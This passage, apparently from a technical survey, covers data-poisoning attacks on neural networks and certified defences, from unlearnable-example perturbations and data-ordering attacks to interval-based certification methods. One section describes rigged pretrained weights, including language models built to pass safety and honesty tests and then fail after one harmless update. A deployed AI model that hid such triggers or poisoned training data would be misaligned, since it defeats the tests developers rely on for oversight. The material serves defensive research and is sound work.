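Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people post photographs that nobody could use to train a network. The person protecting the photographs is then the adversary, and the company that collects them is the developer. The method adds to each image $x_i$ a perturbation $\delta_i$ of at most 8/255 per pixel, chosen to make the training loss as small as possible:

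$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Huang and colleagues train a network for a few steps, adjust the perturbations to lower its loss, and repeat until the network makes almost no errors on the perturbed images. The idea is that an example with no loss has no gradient, so a network learns nothing from it. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 normally reaches about 95% accuracy, and guessing would give 10%. With a separate perturbation for each image, it reached 19.93%, and with one shared perturbation per class, it reached 16.42%.

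Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite. They changed each image to maximise the loss of a network already trained on clean data, while keeping the correct label. With the same limit of 8/255, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images had an accuracy of 6.25%, worse than guessing. With a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 40.14%. On ImageNet, a variant that pushes all images of one class towards a single wrong class lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. Huang and colleagues had also tried loss-raising perturbations for individual images and found them harmless, but they used 20 optimisation steps per image where Fowl and colleagues used 250.

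Both attacks do far more damage than the metagradient attack's 14 points, and neither differentiates through a training run. Their advantage comes from changing all 50,000 images.

### Shortcuts

Surprisingly, lowering the loss and raising it have the same effect. To find out why, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, discarded the images and kept only the perturbations, each labelled with the class of its image. A linear classifier fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the perturbations from four attacks, including those of Huang and Fowl, but only 49.9% of the clean images. The perturbations therefore act as a simple code for the label. A network can lower its training loss by using this code and ignoring the picture, but it then fails on test images, which lack the code. Researchers call such a misleading cue a shortcut.

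A network can easily detect a pattern too faint for people to see because it can add up thousands of pixel values. Suppose that each class has its own random pattern of plus and minus signs, and that the adversary shifts each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 in the direction of its sign. In a unit whose weights are those same signs, the shifts add about 96 to the total. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so for a typical pattern the original image changes the total by only about 14 in either direction.

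Yu and colleagues then generated perturbations from random numbers, without using a network. They drew points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, enlarged each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the result down until it was barely visible. Generating the perturbations took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for the method of Huang and colleagues, and they lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%.

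This is the best evidence that these attacks do not depend on chaotic amplification, because someone who has never looked at a training run cannot exploit a chain of growing errors inside it. The results of Fowl and colleagues also support this. Accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, and random noise of up to 8/255 on every image left it at 90.52%. If training magnified any small change into a large loss of accuracy, random noise would have done much more harm. In the two-valley example, the altered data barely moved either minimum, and instability determined which one training reached. Shortcuts instead change which functions fit the training data most easily, so they can do harm without instability.

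Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested the explanation more directly. They computed perturbations in 41 seconds using only a linear classifier, and a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 12.77% accuracy instead of 92.11%. When they then gave each image a perturbation made for a different, randomly chosen image, the network predicted the perturbation's class for 96.60% of the training images and 96.36% of the test images.

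The perturbations of Fowl and colleagues also add misleading features of a more ordinary kind. If the attack changes a picture of a dog until a trained network classifies it as a cat, the picture contains features that networks associate with cats but is still labeled "dog". A network trained on many such pictures classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues gave the perturbed images the labels that the original network assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

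Shortcuts need not be linear. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) examined an attack whose perturbations follow an autoregressive pattern, in which each pixel value depends on its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, a smaller share than it fitted of clean images, yet the attack works. They also found that poisoned networks often learn something about the images. When they retrained only the last layer of a network poisoned by the attack of Fowl and colleagues, using 5,000 clean images, accuracy reached 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for the features of an untrained network. For the shared perturbations of Huang and colleagues, it reached only 34.09%, so that network had learned no useful features. Low test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a photograph cannot be used for training.

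### A few clean examples undo the harm

Shortcut attacks fail unless the adversary perturbs nearly all of the training data. When Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.85%, slightly more than the 84.30% that a network reached when trained on only the clean 20%.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation. They measured the average gradients of the clean and the perturbed examples during training and found them nearly perpendicular. If the perturbed share is $\alpha$ and the clean loss is $L_c$, one step of gradient descent then changes the clean loss by

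$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

At $\alpha = 0.8$, the network still learns from the clean examples, though only a fifth as fast per step. The last section's attacks on small shares of the data worked because they pointed the poisoned gradient in a harmful direction.

The effect depends on the share of a class's images that are perturbed, rather than the share of the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The trained network recognised those 50 in 16% of clean test photographs and everyone else in 86%. Perturbing all of one's own photographs can therefore reduce recognition even when nobody else takes part.

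### Countermeasures

Adversarial training is the best-known countermeasure. Before each update, the developer changes every training image, within a small limit, to raise the network's loss as much as possible, which makes the network less likely to rely on faint patterns. When training on the images of Fowl and colleagues, this method restored accuracy to 83.01%, but it takes much more computation and lowers accuracy on clean data. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced perturbations optimised against adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then found that networks could learn from these images too if the developer changed the settings of adversarial training.

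Much simpler treatments work against some perturbations. The table shows the accuracy of networks that Liu and colleagues trained on treated CIFAR-10 images.

| Treatment | Clean images | Huang and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shifts and flips | 91.45% | 24.82% | 19.11% | 12.87% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 88.84% | 89.15% | 19.38% | 17.01% |
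| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 87.87% | 55.12% | 78.69% | 50.87% |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 83.90% | 80.94% | 83.14% | 76.71% |

Converting images to greyscale fully counters one attack but barely weakens the other two. Heavy compression works against all three but lowers accuracy on clean images by about eight points.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues exploit the simplicity of the code to remove it. They train a linear classifier on the perturbed images, find the directions in pixel space that its weights span, and subtract each image's component along those directions. According to *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), this works well on shared linear perturbations and less well on autoregressive ones.

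A developer can also train a model to reverse a perturbation. Anyone can run pictures through tools such as Glaze, which artists use to protect their work. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied such protections to a small number of unprotected images and trained a generative model to turn each output back into its original. The model also worked on protected images outside its training data, and networks trained on the cleaned images were almost as accurate as networks trained on unprotected ones.

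Pretraining, which is common, is another obstacle. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on the perturbed images of Huang and colleagues gave 61.82% accuracy, compared with 84.10% on clean ones. One later attack lowered accuracy only to 82.72%. A pretrained network has useful features from the start, so the code is no longer much easier to learn than the picture. Li and colleagues then designed perturbations for this case. They look a few training steps ahead, as MetaPoison does, and adjust the perturbation for one class until it makes the network give that class's label to pictures of other classes. These perturbations lowered accuracy to 14.40%. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also tests attacks on pretrained networks, with different numbers of layers frozen during fine-tuning.

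Each of these attacks worked against the training methods it was designed for, but many failed against the next method. *DiffUE* (2026) mentions one attempt to avoid this cycle of attacks and defenses, a framework that certifies a limit on how much a model can learn from perturbed data.

### Choosing new data at every step

In all the attacks so far, the adversary prepared the poisoned data before training began. An adversary who can observe training as it happens has more options. This is possible in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. In each round, they receive the current weights and send back gradients, or sometimes data.

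A participant who can send any gradient can control the training run. Suppose a batch has 99 honest gradients that average $g$, and the adversary sends $-199g$. The average becomes $(99 - 199)g/100 = -g$, so the step raises the loss as fast as an honest step would have lowered it. An adversary who can only send data has to find an example whose gradient has the same effect.

For some models, an adversary who controls the training examples can easily produce any desired gradient $g$. With a linear model and squared loss, an example $(x, y)$ has the gradient $(\theta \cdot x - y)\,x$. The adversary sends the input $x = g$ with the label $y = \theta \cdot g - 1$, which makes the bracket equal to 1 and the gradient equal to $g$. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, for convex losses in a family of federated systems, an adversary who submits only data can produce essentially the same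 final models as one who submits false gradients. Theorems about false gradients, including proofs that some defences cannot exist, therefore carry over to data poisoning in these systems.

The argument does not hold for neural networks. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) uses a network with 1.6 million weights, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, so no image can produce most of the possible gradients. The adversary therefore approximates the gradient it wants. It knows the current weights and has some data of its own from the same source as the training data, but cannot see the batch. At every step, it computes a malicious gradient, uses gradient descent on the pixels to find images with a similar gradient, and adds them to the batch.

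The most effective malicious gradient, called Little is Enough, takes the average clean gradient and shifts every coordinate by a multiple of that coordinate's usual spread, so that it looks like an unusual but clean gradient. When poisoned images with valid pixel values made up 1% of each batch, three of four runs with plain stochastic gradient descent diverged, and accuracy fell to chance. At the same 1% level, images that imitated a directly reversed gradient slowed training only slightly, although the reversed gradient itself had done severe damage.

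The optimiser made a large difference. With Adam, 1% poison lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poison it was 62.1%, and the network took 22 passes over the data to get there instead of 4. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam normalising the gradient, which keeps the weights from diverging. Instability may help this adversary more than those in the last section, because an adversary who sees the current weights can adjust the poison at every step without predicting how errors will grow. But nobody measured curvature in these runs, so it is unclear whether the divergence involved amplification or just a steady push from the poison.

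The attack was weaker when the images had to stay close to real ones, and when training stopped early. The network was also small, and its clean accuracy was far below that of a ResNet.

### Rearranging clean data

An adversary can do damage without changing a single example. Consider the one-weight network and 1,000 examples, all with the input 1. Half have the label 1 and half the label 0, as might happen when people disagree about a borderline case. With one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

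$$\theta(t+1) = 0.9\,\theta(t) + 0.1\,y$$

The best weight is 0.5, and training on the data in random order typically ends within about 0.11 of it. If all the zeros come first, the weight ends at 1, and if all the ones come first, it ends at 0. The dataset is the same each time, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that this works on neural networks. Their adversary controls only which examples the training program receives and when. It trains a stand-in model, uses it to estimate the loss of each example or batch, and sends them in a harmful order, for instance from the lowest loss to the highest. A single pass in such an order could undo much of what a network had learned. The researchers also planted backdoors by picking batches of clean examples whose combined gradient resembled that of a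 poisoned batch.

Stochastic gradient descent is vulnerable to an adversary who chooses the order of the training data, because its theory assumes that each batch is a random sample whose gradient matches the full-data gradient on average. The stability theorem of Hardt and colleagues makes the same assumption when it averages over the order. A certificate computed for one fixed order remains valid even if an adversary chose that order, but it may then guarantee that the predictions of an already corrupted model will not change.

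### Supplying the starting weights

Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, perhaps after testing it thoroughly. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers can establish how it will respond to further training.

The reason is that many sets of weights compute the same function. Take a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, and any invertible matrix $A$. Replacing the layers with

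$$W_1' = A W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 A^{-1}$$

leaves every output unchanged, because $A^{-1}A$ cancels. The gradients with respect to the weights do change, and so does the effect of an update.

For example, suppose the input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ and both networks have two hidden units. In the plain network the units compute $x_1$ and $x_2$, and in the rigged network they compute $x_1$ and $x_1 + 50x_2$. Both networks give the first unit an output weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so both return $x_1$ for every input. Suppose we then train each network for one step on the input $(1, 0)$ with the label 0, using squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

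| Input | Output before, both networks | Plain network after | Rigged network after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The two networks still look alike on the training example. But the step moved the weight of the rigged network's second unit from 0 to −0.1, and that unit outputs 50 on the input $(0, 1)$, so its contribution to the network's output there jumps from 0 to −5. The adversary can make this jump arbitrarily large by replacing 50 with a larger number, without changing any output before the update or the output on the training example afterward.

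The theorem generalises this to any collection of forbidden answers and any dataset for the update, including a harmless dataset unrelated to those answers. Under mild conditions, a network that passes every test has a counterpart that computes exactly the same function but gives a forbidden answer after one step of gradient descent. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden this way grows without limit as the number of hidden units increases.

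These proofs show that such networks exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The definition of robustness is also strict, since it requires good behaviour after a step of any size. But Bakman and colleagues also built examples by deliberately training language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty, then failed them after one update on unrelated, harmless data.

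A developer who downloads weights therefore needs to either trust the source or examine the weights. Methods that follow training from the actual starting weights examine them automatically. In the example above, such a method would compute the jump to −5 because it uses the weight of 50, not only the function.

### Why a guarantee has to cover the worst case

As with the earlier tests of instability, random trials are a poor guide to the worst case. On CIFAR-10, random noise of 8/255 lowered accuracy by about four points, while the changes that Fowl and colleagues chose lowered it by 88.

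Testing against known attacks is better, but it can also mislead, because an adversary who knows the defence can design an attack around it. Bouaziz and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, a rule that discards the gradients farthest from the rest before averaging. They set it to tolerate 10% false gradients and gave it 5%. Accuracy was 63.2% against reversed gradients but 15.0% against Little is Enough, an attack that keeps its gradients within the normal spread. When the adversary sent images instead of gradients, the rule let through 91% of those made to imitate Little is Enough and about 0.02% of those made to imitate a reversal.

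A guarantee therefore has to hold for every dataset in the permitted set, after the developer has fixed the training procedure. It makes a difference whether the adversary also knows the seed. For any harm $J$,

$$\max_{\tilde{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, J\big(M(\tilde{D}, \theta(0), s)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\, \max_{\tilde{D}}\; J\big(M(\tilde{D}, \theta(0), s)\big)$$

On the left, the adversary commits to a dataset before the developer draws the seed, while on the right, the adversary sees the seed before choosing the dataset. If the developer keeps the seed secret until the data are final, the smaller quantity, on the left, applies, and the developer gets this benefit without giving anything up. The difference between the two quantities can be large when training is unstable.

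### Two worlds with the same data

Some adversaries are too strong for any guarantee. Suppose a developer wants to sort pictures of planes and frogs into two groups. Either planes belong to group 0 and frogs to group 1, or the reverse, and the developer has to learn which from 1,000 labelled pictures.

If an adversary may replace half of the examples, it can flip the labels of half the planes and half the frogs. In the other world, an adversary can flip the labels of the other half. The developer receives exactly the same dataset in both cases: every kind of picture carries the label 0 half the time and the label 1 half the time. Whatever the training method, it returns the same model $M(D)$ in both worlds, or the same distribution of models if it uses random numbers. For any picture, the model's answer is correct in exactly one of the two worlds, so

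$$\text{accuracy}_1\big(M(D)\big) + \text{accuracy}_2\big(M(D)\big) = 1$$

In at least one world, accuracy is 50% or less, no better than chance. A bigger network or a better defence cannot help, because the information is no longer in the data. This is a stronger obstacle than the reachability threshold in the last section, which concerns particular weights and a particular loss.

The argument also applies to small budgets if the two worlds differ only in a small group of images. Suppose 100 of 50,000 training images show a rare type of aircraft. If an adversary relabels 50 of them, or 0.1% of the dataset, the developer can't tell from those images which label is right. The developer can resolve this by assuming that rare aircraft have the same label as other aircraft, but that assumption comes from outside the poisoned examples.

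Even when the adversary changes every example, a limit on the size of each change can preserve the information a learner needs. Suppose that the pictures in one class all have a brightness of 0.4 and those in the other 0.6. An adversary who may shift every picture by 0.1 can give them all a brightness of 0.5, and the two worlds look the same. If the limit is 0.01, the classes stay at least 0.18 apart, and a suitable learner can still separate them perfectly. Attacks that change every example by up to 8/255 also seem to leave enough information to learn from. Adversarial training recovered 83% accuracy on the poisoned images of Fowl and colleagues, so most of the information had survived, but ordinary training failed to use it.

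Trusted data can also solve this problem. One picture with a label known to be correct is enough to tell the two worlds apart, although a realistic problem has many more possible worlds and needs more such examples. The 5,000 clean images that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used to repair poisoned networks served this purpose, as does a pretrained network from a reliable source.

Any useful guarantee therefore assumes that each change is small, that few examples change, or that the adversary cannot alter some part of the input. A method can be used only where its assumptions hold. Certificates based on votes, for example, give no guarantee when every example changes.

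### Is this adversary realistic?

One can object that hardly anyone has such powers. Someone who buys an expired domain can't see a model's weights, let alone send new images at every training step. Shortcut attacks lose most of their effect once a fifth of the data is clean. And a proof that must cover an adversary who can do nearly anything will probably give a vacuous bound.

People usually defend such a guarantee by arguing that it also covers weaker adversaries and that some real adversaries are strong. Participants in federated learning see the weights in every round, a company that sells a dataset controls every example in it, and the publisher of a pretrained model controls the starting weights. Bouaziz and colleagues cite estimates that between 5% and 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, which makes a poisoning budget of 1% look modest for social media data.

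This reply is right only about sound bounds that are tight enough to use. A vacuous bound also covers every weaker adversary, but it is uninformative about all of them. The objection is also right about attacks. A training run that collapses when the adversary can read its weights is poor evidence of what someone could do by editing web pages a year earlier.

The more practical answer is for the developer to remove as many of the adversary's powers as possible. Collecting all the data before training starts rules out attacks that adapt at every step. Shuffling with a private seed rules out harmful data orderings, provided that the developer also controls the training software. Starting from random weights, or from a model whose training the developer knows, rules out rigged starting weights. These measures cost little, except that giving up a downloaded model can be expensive. The adversary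 can then change only the contents of the dataset, and the developer has to decide how many examples someone could have changed and by how much. A proof needs to cover every possible change within those two limits, but none beyond them.

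## Bounding every training run the adversary could cause

A developer who has decided how many examples an adversary may change, and by how much, can get a guarantee by training once with an interval for each weight instead of a single number. If each interval contains every value its weight could have after training on a permitted dataset, anything that holds for all weights inside the intervals also holds for a model trained on any permitted dataset. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Abstract Gradient Training.

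### Abstract Gradient Training, step by step

The algorithm starts from known weights, so every interval begins with zero width. It then repeats four calculations at each training step:

1. Bound the network's output for each example in the batch. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of ends, so a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 times an input between 1.9 and 2.1 lies between 1.71 and 2.31.
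2. Bound each example's gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the network with intervals. This happens once for the original example and once for all the versions of it that the adversary could produce.
3. Combine these gradients into bounds on the batch's average gradient, allowing at most $n$ poisoned examples.
4. Update the intervals. A weight's new lower end is its old lower end minus the learning rate times the highest possible average gradient, and its new upper end is the old upper end minus the learning rate times the lowest.

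The combining rule uses the budget $n$. For a given weight, let $u_i$ be the highest gradient that example $i$ could have if the adversary leaves it alone, and $\tilde u_i$ the highest if the adversary changes it. Both allow for earlier poisoning, because they cover all weights in the current intervals. In a batch of $b$ examples, the average gradient is at most

$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} u_i \;+\; \text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } \tilde u_i - u_i\Big)$$

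Suppose that three examples have highest clean gradients of 1, 2 and 0, and highest poisoned gradients of 4, 3 and 1. Poisoning could add at most 3, 1 and 1 to these clean values. If at most one example can be poisoned ($n = 1$), the sum is at most 3 + 3 = 6, the clean total plus the largest increase, and the average is at most 2. If all three could be poisoned, the average could reach 2.67.

An adversary who can replace examples could insert one with an arbitrarily large gradient. To limit its effect, training has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$, so that $n$ new examples add at most $n\kappa$ to any entry of the sum. The resulting guarantee applies only to models trained with this clipping.

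In the one-weight network with examples $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, suppose the adversary can set the second label anywhere from −2 to 2. After the first training step, the interval for the weight runs from −0.15 to 0.25, and the adversary can reach every value in it. At the second step, the gradient of $(1, 1)$ lies between −1.15 and −0.75, and that of the poisoned example lies between −4.6 and 5. The new interval runs from −0.3625 to 0.5375. The adversary can reach only weights from −0.2625 to 0.4375, so the interval is sound but already too wide.

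After the last step, the algorithm bounds the network's scores for a test input over all weights in the final intervals. It certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible score of every other. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose prediction is both certified and correct.

For the output bounds, Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, a method that bounds each layer's output between linear functions of the input instead of constants. CROWN tended to give tighter bounds for deep networks, while plain intervals could be tighter for shallow, wide ones, so they computed both and kept the narrower result. The whole procedure typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

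### A budget for every batch

The algorithm lets the adversary poison $n$ examples in each batch, and different ones each time, which is more than an adversary with a fixed dataset can do. Allowing this covers some of the last section's adversaries, who send new data at every step, but it makes small batches nearly useless.

Suppose an adversary alters 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and the developer uses batches of 128. Since the adversary may know the order of the data, all 128 images in some batch could be poisoned. A guarantee for the whole dataset therefore has to assume that every batch is entirely poisoned ($n = 128$).

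In a 2025 extension of the method, Sosnin and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption that the adversary does not know the order and the poison is spread at random. A batch then contains 1.28 poisoned images on average. In one pass over the data, the chance that any batch contains more than eight is about 0.3%, so $n = 8$ would nearly always suffice. The guarantee becomes probabilistic, but the probability comes from the developer's shuffling, not from assumptions about which changes the adversary prefers.

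### What the intervals can certify

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a range of tasks, including predicting power consumption from household electricity data. For this task, they used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and batches of 10,000 examples. The adversary could change 100 examples per batch by up to 0.01. The bounds on the error were looser for wider or deeper networks. They were tighter for larger batches, because the same 100 examples had less influence on the average. With a higher learning rate, the network learned faster, but the bounds also loosened faster.

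Flipping a label gives the adversary far more power than slightly changing an input. For a small classifier with 128 hidden units, trained on points that form two interleaved half-moons, flipping five labels loosened the bounds about as much as slightly changing 200 inputs.

The larger experiments cover only fine-tuning, with most of the network frozen. One used a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans. The researchers pretrained it without scans of the rarest disease, drusen. They then fine-tuned only the dense layer, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen, and assumed that an adversary might have tampered with the drusen scans.

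Fine-tuning improves accuracy on clean data, but with enough poisoned scans, the guaranteed accuracy falls below that of the pretrained model. This took about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, with wrong labels only, and about 500 with changes to the images of up to 0.02. Beyond these budgets, a developer who cares only about the guarantee is better off with the pretrained model.

The method did much worse against backdoors, where the adversary can also alter the test image. Even with no poisoned training data, changes of 0.009 to the test images reduced certified accuracy to below 50%. Most of the weakness therefore comes from the finished model or from the bounds on its output, and tighter methods for certifying finished models would help.

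The same researchers fine-tuned the dense layers of PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images, on a video with difficult lighting. The adversary could shift up to 300 recorded angles per batch. The error bound again rose with the number of shifted angles, and how fast it rose depended strongly on the size of the shift. In both experiments, the guarantee assumes that the pretraining data were clean.

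On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Abstract Gradient Training beat a certificate based on random noise only when there were few flips. It never beat a method that takes a vote among 3,000 separately trained models. That method certifies the ensemble, though, whereas Abstract Gradient Training certifies the single model the developer wanted to train.

### Why the intervals swell

According to Sosnin and colleagues, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one weight, the prediction $\theta x$, and the loss $(\theta x - y)^2$, here without the factor of one half used earlier. Let $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and the learning rate be 0.1. The update is

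$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - 0.1 \cdot 2\big(\theta(t) - 1\big) = 0.8\,\theta(t) + 0.2$$

so every step shrinks the difference between two runs to 0.8 of its size. Suppose that an adversary poisons the label only at the first step, after which the weight may lie anywhere from 0.18 to 0.22. All later data are clean. After one more step, the true range is 0.344 to 0.376.

The interval method gives a wider range. It bounds the gradient, which lies between −1.64 and −1.56, and then subtracts 0.1 times this interval from the interval for $\theta$. The lower end becomes 0.18 + 0.156 = 0.336 and the upper end 0.22 + 0.164 = 0.384. To reach 0.384, the weight would have to be 0.22 in the first term of the subtraction and 0.18 inside the gradient. No run can do this, because both terms contain the same $\theta$, but interval subtraction treats the two terms as unrelated.

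The interval's width therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, while the true difference shrinks by a factor of 0.8. After 50 steps, the interval is about 9,100 times its initial width and extends from roughly −181 to 183. Every run is within 0.00002 of 1, so the bound is vacuous even though the training is stable.

For a loss with constant curvature $\lambda$, the two factors are

$$\text{true difference: } |1 - \eta\lambda| \qquad\qquad \text{interval width: } 1 + \eta|\lambda|$$

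The intervals therefore widen as fast as real errors would if the curvature were negative and equally large. A smaller learning rate does not help if training then takes proportionally more steps, because the intervals stay narrow only if the developer trains less in total. With a rate of 0.01 and 500 steps, the interval in the example grows about 20,000-fold.

The intervals also widen when a network has many weights, because the algorithm picks the $n$ worst examples for each weight separately. The set of examples that raises one weight the most may differ from the set that raises another the most. The adversary has to choose one set, but the intervals allow for both extremes at once.

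### Telling loose bounds from unstable training

Wide intervals can also be correct. In the two-valley example, a tiny change in the data decides which valley training enters. The curvature near the ridge is −1, so true differences between runs and interval widths both grow by a factor of about 1.1 per step. Any sound bound must include final weights near both +1 and −1, however precise the arithmetic.

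Even here, intervals include outcomes that cannot happen. The reachable final weights form two tiny clusters, but an interval that contains both also contains the ridge between them, where the loss is 0 rather than about −0.25 as in the valleys. A certificate based on the interval must therefore allow for a much worse model than any permitted dataset produces.

The arithmetic then widens the interval further. If the weight lies between −1 and 1, term-by-term bounds put the gradient $w^3 - w$ between −2 and 2, and the next interval runs from −1.2 to 1.2. After seven steps, the interval extends beyond ±1,700, while real runs stay near the valleys. The width up to ±1 reflects real amplification, and the rest comes from loose bounds.

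Lorenz and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their analysis of FullCert, which also trains with intervals but lets the adversary slightly change every training input and the test input. An exact certifier would converge if and only if ordinary training converged on every permitted dataset, so its failure to converge would reveal a real weakness. Interval bounds can diverge even when ordinary training converges on all of those datasets. Once the interval for the weights contains the optimum, the gradient could point in either direction, so the next interval spreads both ways. This argument assumes a convex loss with a single optimum, where ordinary training is well behaved.

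FullCert's results fit this analysis. Training from scratch, it reached 75% certified accuracy on the half-moons when the adversary could change each coordinate by up to 0.001. On images of ones and sevens, where guessing would give about 50%, it reached 60% for changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual attack size of 8/255 is about 300 times larger. Pretraining the network on 100 trusted examples raised certified accuracy, because the intervals then had less training in which to widen. But certified training adds little when the network starts close to the optimum. Even from the best starting points, certified accuracy only approached the accuracy that pretraining had already achieved.

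### Solving each step exactly

MIBP-Cert, by Lorenz and colleagues, removes much of the looseness in the bounds by treating each training step as an optimisation problem. The variables are the inputs, the weights and every intermediate value in the network. Equations link them, so a quantity that appears twice must have the same value both times.

An example from their paper shows the gain. A network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 2. One hidden unit computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the other computes $x_1 - x_2$. Both set negative values to zero, and the output is the second unit minus the first. Intervals bound the first unit between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, which gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The exact maximum is 0, and reaching 2 would require $x_1$ to be 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second.

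The problem is bilinear because it multiplies weights by inputs, and both can vary. It is also mixed-integer because each hidden unit needs a yes-or-no variable that records whether its value is positive. Gurobi, a commercial solver, finds the lowest and highest value each weight can take after the step, so a network with 102 weights needs 204 optimisations per step. These values become the weight intervals for the next step.

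In the one-weight network, this method finds the true factor of 0.8, so the interval shrinks. In the two-valley example, an interval from −1 to 1 stays the same instead of exploding. The table gives the certified accuracy that Lorenz and colleagues report on the half-moons for three sizes of change. Their figure for FullCert at 0.001 is higher than the 75% for training from scratch, possibly because the starting points differed.

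| Largest change per coordinate | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

Exact steps matter only for the largest change, where they add about ten percentage points. On medical data about breast tumours, MIBP-Cert certified 94% at a change of 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At a change of 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert certified 38%.

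The researchers also report that, at the largest change, results varied far less between seeds for MIBP-Cert than for FullCert, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 11.2 percentage points. The 0.06 cannot be right as printed. With 200 test examples, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, so a mean of 81.4% implies a standard deviation of at least 0.2 points. The 0.06 is probably a fraction, meaning 6 percentage points.

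An optimisation problem can also describe changes that are awkward to express as intervals. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had left questions blank. When the missing answers could be anything, 95.8% of the predictions were certain not to change. When people might have rated their mental health one step too high, the figure was 91.5%. A stable prediction can still be wrong, and the model was right only 56.3% of the time even assuming every answer was accurate.

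### What remains loose, and what it costs

Between steps, MIBP-Cert still replaces the set of reachable weights with a box, with a separate interval for each weight. Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps keep training stable for convex losses, and they saw no divergence in practice. Their argument shows that each possible run approaches the optimum, but it does not account for replacing the reachable set with a box, which can widen the bounds even when all runs converge.

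Take a network that predicts the sum of three weights, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3 - y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The exact update for the first weight is

$$\theta_1(t+1) = 0.9\,\theta_1(t) - 0.1\,\theta_2(t) - 0.1\,\theta_3(t) + 0.1\,y$$

No step increases the distance between two runs, but the box still grows. If each weight has an interval of width 1, the new interval for $\theta_1$ has width 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. After 50 steps, the box is 117 times as wide as at the start. Ordinary interval subtraction would widen it by a factor of 1.3 per step, or about 498,000 over 50 steps, so exact steps help a lot but don't stop the growth. Adding a little weight decay gives the loss a single optimum, but with a decay of 0.1, the box still grows by 9% per step.

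The experiments were probably too short for this growth to matter. Training usually took 5 to 10 passes over the half-moons, and each pass was a single step because one batch held all 100 training points. One pass took 19 seconds, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 seconds for the interval methods. The time per pass rises steeply with network size, from 4.8 seconds with 102 weights to 27.7 seconds with 152. Larger perturbations are also harder, because more hidden units could be either positive or zero. In the first two steps with batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches for changes of up to 0.01 and 174,552 for changes of up to 0.1.

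Sosnin and colleagues describe a range of compromises. The solver can handle several training steps in one problem and box the weights less often. It can replace the box with a polytope, a shape with slanted faces that preserves some of the relations between weights. It can also replace every product and every yes-or-no variable with linear constraints, which makes the problem much easier to solve but loosens the bounds somewhat.

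### Solving the whole run as one problem

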